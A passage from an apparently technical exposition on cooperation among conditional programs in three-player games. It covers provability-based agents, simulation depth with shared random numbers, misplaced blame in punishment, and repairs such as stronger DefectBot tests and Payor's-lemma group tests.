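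## Cycles of suspicion and misplaced blame

In the group with the extra program D, refusals spread in a fixed order, starting with C. Conditions can also be circular, so that each program's choice depends on the next one's and no program is the first to refuse. Programs that simulate one another can get stuck in a similar loop, in which the simulations never finish. Even when the simulations do finish, the programs may blame one that was only retaliating.

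### Three programs in a circle

Suppose that A, B and C play the group game and that each checks only one of the others: A checks B, B checks C, and C checks A. If each contributes only on proof that the next one contributes, the formulas are

A ↔ □B, B ↔ □C, C ↔ □A,

where each letter stands for "this program contributes". Every row of the stage table starts at 1 and stays there, so all three contribute.

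Now suppose that each program contributes unless it can prove that the next one keeps its unit, as CupodBot does in pairs:

A ↔ ¬□¬B, B ↔ ¬□¬C, C ↔ ¬□¬A.

Löb's theorem now implies that all three programs keep their units, because a proof that they all do so would make them do so. All three rows are 0 from stage 0 onwards, and each program ends with 1 unit instead of 2. Each program's suspicion is justified only by the suspicion of the others. If CooperateBot took C's place, B's row would be 0, 1, 1 and A's would be 0, 0, 1, and everyone would contribute.

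The two kinds of program can also share a circle. Let A and B keep their units only on proof that the next program does, while C needs a proof that A contributes:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that B keeps its unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A contributes** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PA proves that C keeps its unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B contributes** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C contributes**: PA proves that A contributes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

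A and B contribute and C doesn't, so A and B end with 4/3 units each and C with 7/3. C contributes only if it finds a proof in PA that A contributes. A does contribute, but PA can't prove it, because A contributes only when its search for a proof about B fails, and PA can't prove such failures. A's row is 1 only from stage 2, so the proof needs PA+2, and PA+1 is not enough. If C searched in PA+2, its row would be 1 at every stage and all three would contribute.

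There are four possible mixtures, apart from renaming the programs:

| Programs that need a proof before they contribute | Who contributes | A ends with | B ends with | C ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | A | 2/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| C | A and B | 4/3 | 4/3 | 7/3 |
| none | nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When only B and C need a proof to contribute, A contributes alone and the other two exploit it. B keeps its unit because C does. PA can't prove that B keeps its unit, so A never finds the proof that would stop it from contributing.

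Duclaux and colleagues' symmetry argument for DupocBot and CupodBot can be used to check the table. Exchanging "contribute" and "keep" throughout all three programs should reverse every move. This exchange turns the top row into the bottom row, and the mixture with one contributor into the mixture with two. Their theorem covers only two players, but the stage tables give the same result for three.

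### A circle that contradicts itself

In the circles so far, each program was designed to match the next one. Suppose instead that A contributes if and only if B does, B if and only if C does, and C if and only if A does *not*. No outcome is stable, because A and B must both do what C does, but C must do the opposite of A. The same problem arose with the earlier pair, in which B matched C and C did the opposite of B.

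In a longer circle where each program either matches the next one or does the opposite, the number of stable outcomes depends on how many programs do the opposite. If that number is even, exactly two outcomes are stable. If it is odd, none are, because assuming that a program cooperates implies, once the choices are traced around the circle, that it defects, and assuming that it defects implies that it cooperates.

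Real programs still have to do something. If each "if" means "if I can prove it", the formulas are A ↔ □B, B ↔ □C and C ↔ □¬A:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A contributes**: PA proves that B contributes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B contributes**: PA proves that C contributes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C contributes**: PA proves that A keeps its unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

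All three keep their units. C was meant to contribute if A didn't, and A doesn't, but proving this takes PA+3. This time, letting C search in PA+3 wouldn't help. C's row would stay at 1 until stage 4, which would keep B's at 1 until stage 5 and A's until stage 6. A would then still be contributing at stage 3, so C would stop contributing, and all three would again keep their units.

The result also depends on where the "not" goes. "C contributes if it can prove that A doesn't" is □¬A, while "C contributes unless it can prove that A does" is ¬□A. With ¬□A, the rows are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for A, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 for B and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 for C. C contributes alone and ends with 2/3 of a unit. The specification "C if not A" could mean either, so anyone predicting the outcome needs to look at the code.

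### Simulations that multiply

Programs that simulate each other avoid questions of provability, but they have to finish. The ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with probability ε, always finishes with a single opponent. With two, each call starts 2(1 − ε) more on average, and for small ε most calls never finish. We can derive the chance of finishing in four steps:

1. Let h be the probability that a call finishes. It finishes if the program cooperates outright, or if it starts two simulations and both finish. So h = ε + (1 − ε)h².
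2. This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε).
3. To see which one applies, let f(t) be the probability that a call finishes with at most t layers of simulations below it. Then f(0) = ε and f(t) = ε + (1 − ε)f(t − 1)².
4. f(0) is less than ε/(1 − ε). If f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then f(t) is at most ε + ε²/(1 − ε), which equals ε/(1 − ε). So f(t) never exceeds this value, however many layers we allow.

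The appendix to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* uses the last two steps to show that the chance of finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε). This bound is exact when ε is below 1/2, because f(t) rises towards a solution of the equation and can't pass the smaller solution. If ε is at least 1/2, the program always finishes, but it cooperates at least half the time with a program that always defects.

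With ε = 0.05, the chance of finishing is 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from cooperating outright, since f(0) is 5 per cent, f(1) is 5.24 per cent and f(2) is 5.26 per cent.

Suppose each program now defects if its simulations haven't finished within a time limit, which allows 100 rounds of simulation with a single opponent. In pairs, each program finishes and cooperates with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99 per cent. In the group of three, each contributes at most 1 time in 19. Since they draw their random numbers independently, all three contribute at most once in 6,859 encounters, and each ends with about 1.05 units on average instead of 2. Someone who tested only the pairs would expect nearly full cooperation.

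A faster computer barely helps BudgetBot here, although it did in pairs. Each layer contains on average 1.9 times as many simulations as the one above it, so a machine ten times as fast gets through only three or four more layers. Those layers add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of finishing.

One program that runs both of the others can be enough to cause this. Suppose that A runs B and C, while B and C each run only A. If a is the probability that A finishes and b the probability that B or C does, then

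a = ε + (1 − ε)b² and b = ε + (1 − ε)a.

With ε = 0.05, a is about 6 per cent and b about 11 per cent. B and C each start at most one simulation, but when they simulate A, it may start two more. If A simulated only one of the others, all three would finish with probability 1. Only A's code is overly cautious, but B and C also run out of time and defect.

### Blaming a program that was only retaliating

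A program can avoid multiplying simulations by picking one of the others at random, running it and copying its move. In the group game this works well. Suppose that player 1 keeps its unit with probability q, while players 2 and 3 use the random method. Let p be the probability that player 2 keeps its unit. Player 2 runs player 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2 and player 3 with the same probability, and player 3 also keeps its unit with probability p. So

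p = q(1 − ε)/2 + p(1 − ε)/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

If player 1 always keeps its unit and ε is 0.05, the other two keep theirs about 90 per cent of the time. Player 1 ends with about 1.13 units on average, well below the 2 it would have had by contributing.

When player 2 runs player 3 and sees it keep its unit, player 3 may only be responding to player 1. This doesn't matter, because player 2 would respond in the same way to either of them. It matters in games where a punishment has to be aimed at somebody. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with three players:

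- Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 points and the others nothing.
- Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect on anyone's points, or punish one of the others. Punishing player 2 (P₂) takes 3 points from player 2 and gives them to player 3. Punishing player 3 (P₃) does the reverse.

The cases that matter are these:

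| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Points for player 1 | Points for player 2 | Points for player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | D | C | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| C | D | D | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| P₂ | D | D | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| P₃ | D | D | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Suppose that player 2 defects and player 3 defects in retaliation. Player 2 still gets 8 points, more than the 6 it would get by cooperating, so player 3's retaliation alone doesn't deter it. If player 1 also plays P₂, player 2 drops to 5 and would have done better to cooperate. But if player 1 plays P₃ by mistake, player 2 gets 11 and player 3, which was only retaliating, gets 5.

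Player 1 runs player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or it may have run player 3, seen a defection and retaliated. The simulation returns D in both cases, but the correct punishment is P₂ (against player 2) in the first case and P₃ (against player 3) in the second.

We can calculate how much this costs. Let ε be 0.05, and suppose that player 1 runs each of the others with probability 0.475 and punishes whichever one it sees defecting. Players 2 and 3 run each other with probability 0.95 and retaliate. If player 2 now always defects:

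- It gains 5 points from defecting.
- Player 3 retaliates 95 per cent of the time, which costs player 2 an average of 2.85 points.
- Player 1 correctly plays P₂ 47.5 per cent of the time, but it plays P₃ 45.1 per cent of the time because it ran player 3 and saw the retaliation. The two nearly cancel, and player 2 loses only 0.07 points on average.

Player 2 therefore gains about 2.08 points by defecting. Player 1 punishes somebody in more than nine out of ten encounters, but the punishment has almost no deterrent effect.

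Watching one player more closely only shifts the incentive to defect to another player. If player 1 always uses its simulation on player 2, player 2 loses 0.70 points by defecting. But if player 3 defects, player 2 retaliates and player 1 punishes player 2 for retaliating, which earns player 3 about 4.86 points more than cooperating.

No other division of player 1's attention works either. Let w₂ and w₃ be the probabilities that player 1 runs player 2 and player 3, and let r be the probability that player 3 retaliates. Player 2 gains

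5 − 3r − 3(w₂ − w₃r)

points by always defecting. Since r is at most 1, this can be zero or less only if w₂ exceeds w₃ by at least 2/3. Deterring player 3 requires w₃ to exceed w₂ by at least 2/3, and both can't be true. The appendix also rules out the odd-looking policy of punishing whichever player did *not* appear to defect.

Player 1 can use player 2's source code to test why player 2 defected, but the test can be fooled. Player 1 runs player 2 with CooperateBot in player 3's place, and if player 2 then cooperates, its original defection looks like retaliation. However, player 2 can recognise CooperateBot and cooperate only in the test, which is also why the simple test for niceness failed. Player 1 has to determine who defected *first*, and a single simulated move doesn't contain that information.

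### Misplaced blame in repeated games

Players also misplace blame in games where they cannot read each other's code. In models of *indirect reciprocity*, players meet changing partners over many rounds and help those they consider good. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulates what happens when each player forms its own opinions.

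Hilbe and colleagues tested the "leading eight", the rules that earlier research had found to keep cooperation stable when everyone shares the same opinions. All eight count helping a good player as good and refusing to help one as bad, but they differ on how to treat bad players. In each round of the model, one random player decides whether to give up some of their own payoff to help another. In the main simulations, each bystander has a 90 per cent chance of seeing the decision, and each one who sees it has a 5 per cent chance of misreading it. Those who see it then update their opinions of the player who made it.

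Suppose that Ann misreads something Carl did and considers him bad, while everyone else considers him good. Following her rule, Ann refuses to help Carl. The others see her refuse to help a good player and decide that she is bad. If they all use stern judging, a rule under which helping a bad player is also bad, Ann's mistake also makes her think badly of anyone who helps Carl.

One set of simulations had 90 players, with 30 using one of the leading-eight rules, 30 always helping and 30 never helping. After 2 million interactions, players who used stern judging had effectively random opinions of everyone, and those who used judging, another strict rule, considered everyone bad. Under four of the leading-eight rules, players approve when a bad player refuses to help another bad player, so the players who never helped could earn good reputations by refusing one another. Users of these four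 rules considered between 31 and 50 per cent of the players who never helped to be good.

Hilbe and colleagues then let 50 players imitate whoever was doing well, with the benefit of help set at five times its cost. Players used four of the eight rules less than 1 per cent of the time. Only consistent standing dominated both the players who always helped and those who never did, and players used it 89 per cent of the time. Even when everyone used consistent standing and saw every interaction, cooperation fell below 70 per cent once players misread more than 5 per cent of what they saw.

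The bystanders who condemn Ann are in much the same position as player 1, because they see a refusal but not the opinion behind it. However, players in Ann's group can disagree only if they use different rules, start with different opinions, or miss or misread something. Player 1 can't tell whom to punish even though its simulations show every move correctly. A conditional program also acts only once, whereas Ann's group has many rounds in which to spread a mistake or recover from it. The simulations of repeated play are therefore good evidence that blame can spread this way, but their percentages don't predict how often conditional programs will fail.

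Later work suggests which rules are most at risk. In the model of *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity with private assessment*, all the rules that sustain cooperation let a good player keep a good reputation after helping a bad one. Only half of the leading eight have this feature. Under the others, cooperative players lose their good reputations whenever they help somebody whom an observer happens to consider bad. PrudentBot's DefectBot test is similarly strict, since it rejects a program for cooperating with a defector. But consistent standing also penalizes helping bad players, and it did best of the eight in the imitation experiment, so this feature alone doesn't determine how well a rule does.

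Disagreement can also remove non-transitive triples by destroying cooperation. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) reports that judging, one of the leading eight social norms, splits a fully connected society into many hostile groups. In this pattern, called *weak balance*, two players who are both on good terms with a third are always on good terms with each other, so there are no non-transitive triples. Yet judging produces the least cooperation of the leading eight. If the number of non-transitive triples in a set of programs falls, it helps to check whether missing links formed or existing ones broke.

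Sharing opinions removes the disagreements, but groups can still get stuck. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a public goods game in which each player has a single reputation and everyone judges by the same rule. With three players and doubled contributions, this is the group game used here. Under the best rules, a good player contributes if both partners are good and withholds if exactly one is bad. With error rates of 2 per cent, all 128 of these rules achieve more than 91 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation.

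For 12 of the 128, however, the outcome depends on where the population starts. If enough players have good reputations at first, most players keep contributing. Below a tipping point, players with bad reputations meet too few partners in good standing to restore their own, until almost everyone has a bad reputation and contributions nearly stop. Models of pairs with shared reputations have no such tipping point and settle at the same level of good reputation wherever they start.

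## Changing the programs so that the group cooperates

Because conditional programs act only once, their authors have to prevent failures by changing the code before the encounter. One author can make some of these changes alone, but other changes require all the authors to agree on something first.

### Strengthening the DefectBot test

PrudentBot and program X defect against each other because PA+1 can't prove that X defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot's author can repair this by running the DefectBot test in PA+2:

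PrudentBot₂(Z) ↔ □Z(PrudentBot₂) ∧ □(¬□□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)).

In a stage table, the new test ignores stages 0 and 1, while the old one ignored only stage 0. X's row against DefectBot is 1, 1, 0, 0, so X now passes at every stage. PrudentBot and X then need only proofs about whether the other cooperates. Both rows stay at 1, so the two programs cooperate. In the earlier tournament of six programs, this raises PrudentBot's score from 11 points to 13 and X's from 9 to 11, while FairBot's stays at 11.

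The same change fixes the group of three in which every pair cooperated but nobody contributed. In that group, B's row with DefectBot in A's place was also 1, 1, 0, 0. If A tests in PA+2, then B passes, all three contribute, and each ends with 2 units instead of 1.

To generalize, let Xₘ be the program with m boxes, Xₘ(Z) ↔ □ᵐZ(Xₘ), so that X₁ is FairBot and X₂ is X. Let PrudentBotₙ be the version of PrudentBot that runs its DefectBot test in PA+n.

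1. Against DefectBot, Xₘ's formula is □ᵐ⊥. Its row is 1 from stage 0 to stage m − 1 and 0 afterwards.
2. The test in PA+n ignores stages 0 to n − 1. It fails if the row has a 1 at stage n or later.
3. If m is at most n, there is no such 1. The test holds at every stage, both programs start at 1, and nothing brings either of them down. They cooperate.
4. If m is greater than n, Xₘ has a 1 at stage n. The test fails from stage n + 1, so PrudentBotₙ drops to 0 there, and Xₘ follows m stages later. They defect.

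PrudentBotₙ cooperates with Xₘ exactly when m ≤ n, so every PrudentBotₙ defects against Xₙ₊₁, the program with n + 1 boxes. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+k has the same row against DefectBot as Xₖ₊₁, so a PrudentBot must test in at least PA+(k + 1) to cooperate with it.

Barasz and colleagues remark that a much higher PA+n lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without sacrificing safety. PrudentBot stays safe because the other half of its formula still requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. If the DefectBot test wrongly let a program through, PrudentBot would get 3 from it instead of 5, but never 0. CooperateBot has a 1 at every stage, so it fails the test for every n.

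Authors don't need to agree on n either, because all versions of PrudentBot have the row 1, 0, 0, 0 against DefectBot and so pass one another's tests. But a partial upgrade can create a non-transitive triple. In a set of two PrudentBots and X, the PrudentBots cooperate with each other, but each PrudentBot and X defect against each other. If one PrudentBot moves to PA+2, it and X cooperate, and it still cooperates with the other PrudentBot, but the other PrudentBot and X still defect against each other. The upgraded program and X each gain 2 points and the other PrudentBot loses nothing, so adding a non-transitive triple isn't by itself a reason to reject a change.

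Strengthening PrudentBot's *first* test is riskier. An author might do this to gain the cooperation of WaitFairBot, which with K = 1 requires a partner that searches in PA+2. A PrudentBot with its first test in PA+2 has the row 1, 1, 1, 0 against DefectBot, so it needs a DefectBot test in PA+3 to cooperate even with its own copies. The original PrudentBot, which tests in PA+1, defects against this new version, so the author gains WaitFairBot's cooperation but loses that of every PrudentBot that has not made a similar change.

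To avoid choosing n, a program could accept an opponent if *some* PA+n proves that it defects against DefectBot. It would cooperate with every Xₘ and still defect against CooperateBot. However, its test refers to infinitely many systems, which a modal agent's formula can't do, and the stage table gives the wrong answer for it. At any numbered stage, we can choose n so high that no earlier stage counts in the test, so even CooperateBot seems to pass. Barasz and colleagues list studying programs with such tests among their open problems.

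### Dropping the DefectBot test

Removing PrudentBot's DefectBot test turns it into FairBot. This restores cooperation with every Xₘ, ends the exploitation of CooperateBot and makes the failing group of three contribute. FairBot is still unexploitable, and PrudentBot's author can make the change without anyone else's agreement. However, FairBot scores 2 points less than PrudentBot would for each CooperateBot in the set.

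Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot a real drawback, because CooperateBot would cooperate anyway and FairBot gains nothing by cooperating. They also argue that PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some of these, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore what others will do, while others, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, respond meaningfully to it. They don't expect to meet agents like TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot.

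TrollBot is indeed contrived, but a program that penalises PrudentBot need not be. Suppose an author has many simple programs in use that always cooperate, and wants to protect them. The author could write GuardBot, which requires its opponent to cooperate with CooperateBot as well:

GuardBot(Z) ↔ □Z(GuardBot) ∧ □Z(CooperateBot).

GuardBot is unexploitable and passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test, but the two still defect:

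| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **GuardBot cooperates with PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **PrudentBot cooperates with GuardBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

FairBot cooperates with both PrudentBot and CooperateBot, but PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the three form another non-transitive triple. A stronger DefectBot test doesn't help, because PrudentBot would still exploit CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if two modal agents ever behave differently towards a modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. This means no test is best in every set of programs.

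Whether to keep the test depends on which other programs are in the set. Compared with FairBot, PrudentBotₙ gains 2 points for each CooperateBot and loses 2 for each GuardBot and each Xₘ with more than n boxes. Raising n removes losses and keeps the gains, so an author who is willing to exploit unconditional cooperators should try raising n before dropping the test. Using a stronger system for the test also helps in the group game. With its test in PA+1, A lost one unit when one partner was tolerant and the other strict. With the test in PA+2, A ends with 2 units in that case, 2 with two strict partners and 7/3 with two tolerant ones, so it never does worse than it would without the test.

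A comment on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposed a variant of PrudentBot that would defect against CooperateBot without referring to DefectBot. The program cooperates if PA proves both that the opponent cooperates if the program's cooperation is provable, and that the opponent defects if the program's defection is provable. The commenter later noticed that it seems to fail against FairBot. At stage 0 everything is provable, yet FairBot cooperates, so the second implication is false there and the program defects from stage 1 onwards. Assuming also that PA is consistent, the program cooperates with FairBot but also with CooperateBot. This was unavoidable, because Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent needs to refer to a third program to treat FairBot and CooperateBot differently.

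### A common test for the whole group

Instead of adjusting individual tests, the authors can all adopt the same one. Critch's theorem for three programs, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, supplies such a test. Write E for "all three programs cooperate" and □E for "all three systems prove E". Each program cooperates if its own system proves □E → E, so if all three systems prove it, E is true. This is what Payor's lemma needs:

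**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

The six-line proof given with the theorem earlier relies on only two rules about □, and both hold for "provable in all three systems". If PA proves φ, all three systems prove it, because each one extends PA. And if all three prove both φ → ψ and φ, all three prove ψ. When everyone uses PA, the stage table gives an even shorter proof:

1. Suppose that x is 0 at some stage, and let s be the first such stage.
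2. At every stage before s, x is 1, so □x → x is 1 too.
3. Therefore □(□x → x) is 1 at stage s.
4. By the assumption of the lemma, x is then 1 at stage s, which contradicts line 1. So x is 1 at every stage, and PA proves it.

Requiring a proof in every member's system limits the group to what those systems have in common. Suppose that A uses PA+1, B uses PA, and C uses PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The common system is PA, because the only addition to PA's axioms is the statement "either PA is consistent or it isn't", which adds nothing. This holds even though A's and C's systems contradict each other.

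A comment on the 2025 forum post *Comparing Payor & Löb* likens the test to an assurance contract, in which donors promise to pay only if enough others promise too. Signing such a contract is an easier decision than giving money unconditionally, and once everyone has signed, the project goes ahead.

Readers of Critch's post worried that a program might cooperate for a bad reason, having proved that E has *no* proof. James Payor's reply, that a program can't prove this within its own system, is sound if all the members use the same system, but it fails for a member whose system is stronger than the common one. Suppose that A uses PA+1 and B uses PA, while C is a DefectBot whose listed system is PA. Now E is false, and PA can prove that it is. PA+1 knows that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA does *not* prove E, and the condition holds for the bad reason:

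| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three systems prove E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| □E → E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **A contributes**: PA+1 proves □E → E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B contributes**: PA proves □E → E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A contributes alone and ends with 2/3 of a unit, while B and C end with 5/3 each. The theorem still guarantees that three programs with this test cooperate with one another, but it doesn't protect them from a program that lacks the test.

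The gap closes if each program requires all three systems, not just its own, to prove □E → E. Payor's lemma still applies, so a group of such programs still cooperates. By Löb's theorem for the common system, each program now cooperates only if all three systems prove E. If at least one of the systems proves only true statements, E is therefore true whenever a program cooperates, so nobody is exploited, even a member whose own system is unsound.

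Limits on proof length raise the same problem. A program with a long search could check every short proof, confirm that none of them proves E, and therefore cooperate with DefectBot. To avoid this, one commenter suggests searching for proofs of gradually increasing length i, while assuming in the condition that cooperation has a proof of length i + C, for a constant C. The program's search is then never long enough to check all the proofs that its condition refers to. The comment doesn't include a worked-out proof that this version works.

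If every author adopts the common test, the failing group of three cooperates, and A can even keep its DefectBot test. With DefectBot in A's place, B and C both have the row 1, 0, 0, 0, which passes in PA+1. But A could also have an extra test that the others fail. Suppose its author mistakenly runs the DefectBot test in PA instead of PA+1, so that stage 0 counts:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
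| B and C pass A's extra test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A contributes** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| □E → E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B and C contribute**: PA proves □E → E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If one program, here A, uses the wrong proof system, none of the three contributes. B and C use the common test correctly, and by withholding they avoid contributing while A keeps its unit. Before relying on the common test, the programmers therefore need to check that nobody has added a condition that can fail when E is provable.

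The programs also need a shared definition of E. *Comparing Payor & Löb* notes that the test is a fixed strategy for a known game and assumes a definition of "cooperation". In the group game the definition is obvious, but programs that divide a prize would first have to agree on the division. The members must also know which programs are in the group and which proof system each one uses.

If all the programs use PA, Payor's test leads to the same outcome as looking for a proof of E. Its proof is shorter, and the test may also work for programs that are uncertain. *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes cooperation based on Löb's theorem as fragile, because a small difference in the strength of two trusted systems can decide whether the programs cooperate. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* extends the lemma to a probabilistic logic, though its author later added that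 the post's framing was somewhat confused and shouldn't be taken literally.

### A shared source of random numbers

None of these changes helps programs that simulate one another. In groups, their simulations multiply because each simulated program may independently start more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this problem by fixing the simulation depth in advance.

All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then follows these steps:

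1. Count the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, act at once without running anything.
3. Otherwise, run all the programs, including yourself, in T rounds. In round 1, remove the first T numbers from the sequence before passing it on. In round 2, remove the first T − 1, and so on.
4. Look at what everyone did in these rounds and choose an action.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. Then T is 2. In round 1 the programs receive a sequence that starts with 0.02, so they act immediately. In round 2 they receive 0.31, 0.02, so each of them runs round 1 and responds to it. The real programs respond to both rounds. Every simulated program has a smaller T than the program that runs it, so the process ends unless no number is ever below ε, which has probability 0.

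Running the programs can still be very slow. With three players, a program with T = 1 makes 4 calls, counting itself, and each increase of 1 in T multiplies that number by 4. The average value of T is 19 when ε is 0.05, and 4¹⁹ is about 275 billion. But most of these calls are repeats. If a program stores each result and reuses it, it only has to run 3T simulations, or 57 when T is 19.

The rounds also show who defected first, which solves the problem of misplaced blame. In the earlier example with three players, player 1 can now punish whoever defected in the earliest round. If player 2 always defects, it gains 5 points when T is 0, because nobody has yet seen anything. In all other cases, player 3 retaliates and player 1 punishes the right player, so player 2 gets 5 points instead of 6. Its average gain is

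5ε − (1 − ε) = 6ε − 1,

which is negative if ε is below 1/6. With ε = 0.05, player 2 loses 0.70 points by defecting, whereas it gained about 2.08 when player 1 picked one player at random to simulate.

The paper proves that this works for any game with finitely many players and actions. For small enough ε, the programs can sustain every combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. The proof treats the simulated rounds as a repeated game that may end after any round. A simulated program can't tell how many rounds come after its own, just as a player in such a game can't tell which round is the last.

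Programs may also have private random numbers. A simulation can't show what these will be in the real encounter, so if a simulated program uses them, the other programs receive a special mark in place of its action and can punish it for that.

This repair requires more coordination than changing one program's test. The programs need a common random source, and the theorem about payoffs assumes that they all use the same ε. They also remain exploitable with probability ε, because a program acts without observing anything when T = 0.

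#### When private random numbers are enough

Programs without a common source can use the same method with private sequences. Each program has its own T and passes shortened versions of its own sequence to the programs it runs. The simulations still end, but the real programs may respond to different numbers of rounds.

This makes no difference if the payoffs are *additively separable*, meaning each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The paper proves that private numbers are then enough to sustain any payoffs the players can reach with independent actions, again if each player gets strictly more than the others could hold that player down to. The blame example and the group game both have such payoffs. In the group game, each contribution adds 2/3 of a unit to everybody's total.

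Suppose all three programs in the group game contribute when T is 0 and otherwise contribute only if everyone did so in every simulated round. They then always contribute. If DefectBot replaces one of them, each of the other two contributes only when its own T is 0. With ε = 0.05, DefectBot ends with about 1.07 units on average, while its author could have had 2 units by contributing.

Private numbers fail when two players have to punish at the same moment. The paper's example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who can each cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

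- If all three cooperate, each gets 10 pieces.
- If pirate 1 defects and at most one of the others hires a lawyer, pirate 1 gets 14.
- If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

If the programs share a source of random numbers, pirates 2 and 3 see a defection in the same simulated rounds and both hire lawyers, so pirate 1 does better by cooperating. If each program has private random numbers, pirate 1's program can defect when the number just after the first one below ε is less than 3/4. The simulations only remove numbers from the front, so this number stays the same in all the simulations that one program runs. Pirate 2 therefore sees pirate 1 defect either in every simulated round or in none. The same is true of pirate 3, whose number is independent of pirate 2's and of the one that decides pirate 1's real action.

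Each of the other pirates sees the defections with probability 3/4, but both see them only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 gets 10¾ pieces on average if they respond with lawyers, and 10 21/32 if they respond by defecting. Both averages are more than 10, so the cooperative outcome isn't an equilibrium.

Cleverer simulations don't help. The paper considers all programs that use the others' code only by running it and that don't punish anyone by failing to finish. Each such program can respond only to deviations at a lower simulation depth than its own, which leads to a contradiction:

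1. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever its depth is at least t.
2. Only lawyers could deter this. They do so only if pirate 2 reaches depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
3. Pirate 2 could then defect at depth t + 1 and above. Deterring this requires pirate 1 to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4.
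4. But t was the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with that probability.

These programs can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates without a common source of randomness. Tennenholtz's programs can do so without one because they compare texts instead of running one another, but their cooperation fails as soon as somebody rewrites a line.

### Settling for a subgroup

If one program can't be repaired, the others may still do better by cooperating without it. In the group game, two contributors end with 4/3 units each, compared with 1 each if nobody contributes. Two programs can achieve this if each contributes when it finds a proof that the other contributes. By Löb's theorem, both then contribute whatever the third does, and neither can exploit the other.

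In larger groups, a subgroup gains by contributing only if it includes more than half of the players. If k of n players contribute and the pot doubles, each contributor ends with 2k/n units, which is more than 1 only if k is greater than n/2. A group of four therefore needs three contributors, and a group of ten needs six.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the outsider does best of all:

| | Each program if all three cooperate | Each member of a cooperating pair | The outsider | Each program if nobody cooperates |
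|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group game | 2 | 4/3 | 7/3 | 1 |
| Pair games | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In the group game, a program gains 1/3 of a unit by not contributing if its partners will contribute without it. Once B and C have settled on cooperating as a pair, A's author has no reason to repair A, and if A already contributes, its author has a reason to replace it with DefectBot. B and C could try to limit their cooperation as a pair to cases where A is unable to cooperate, but A's author can write a program that only appears unable to.

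Each author would also prefer somebody else to be in the subgroup. A shared random number could decide who stays out, which would give each program 5/3 units on average. That is fair, and better than the 1 unit each gets if nobody contributes, but less than the 2 units each gets if all three do. Barasz and colleagues leave open how such coalitions would form and bargain.

Pair games don't have this problem because B and C can cooperate with each other and defect against A. A then earns 2 points, and would earn 6 if its author made it cooperate with both. So in pair games a subgroup gives the outsider a strong reason to join, while in the group game it gives the outsider a reason to stay out. The group game would resemble pair games if its rules let the contributors keep the pot to themselves. Two contributors would then end with 2 units each and the outsider with 1.

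A fallback to a subgroup is therefore safest in pair games. In the group game, it suits cases where the outsider can't change, for example because nobody maintains it anymore. If all the authors can still edit their programs, requiring everyone's contribution gives them a better incentive to contribute, because a program that refuses then ends with 1 unit instead of the 7/3 it would get under the fallback.

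### Which repair cures which failure

| Failure | Stronger DefectBot test | No DefectBot test | Common group test | Shared random numbers | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot and X defect against each other | Cured in PA+2 | Cured | Cured if both adopt it | No | No |
| PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot | No | Cured | Cured if it replaces both of PrudentBot's tests | No | No |
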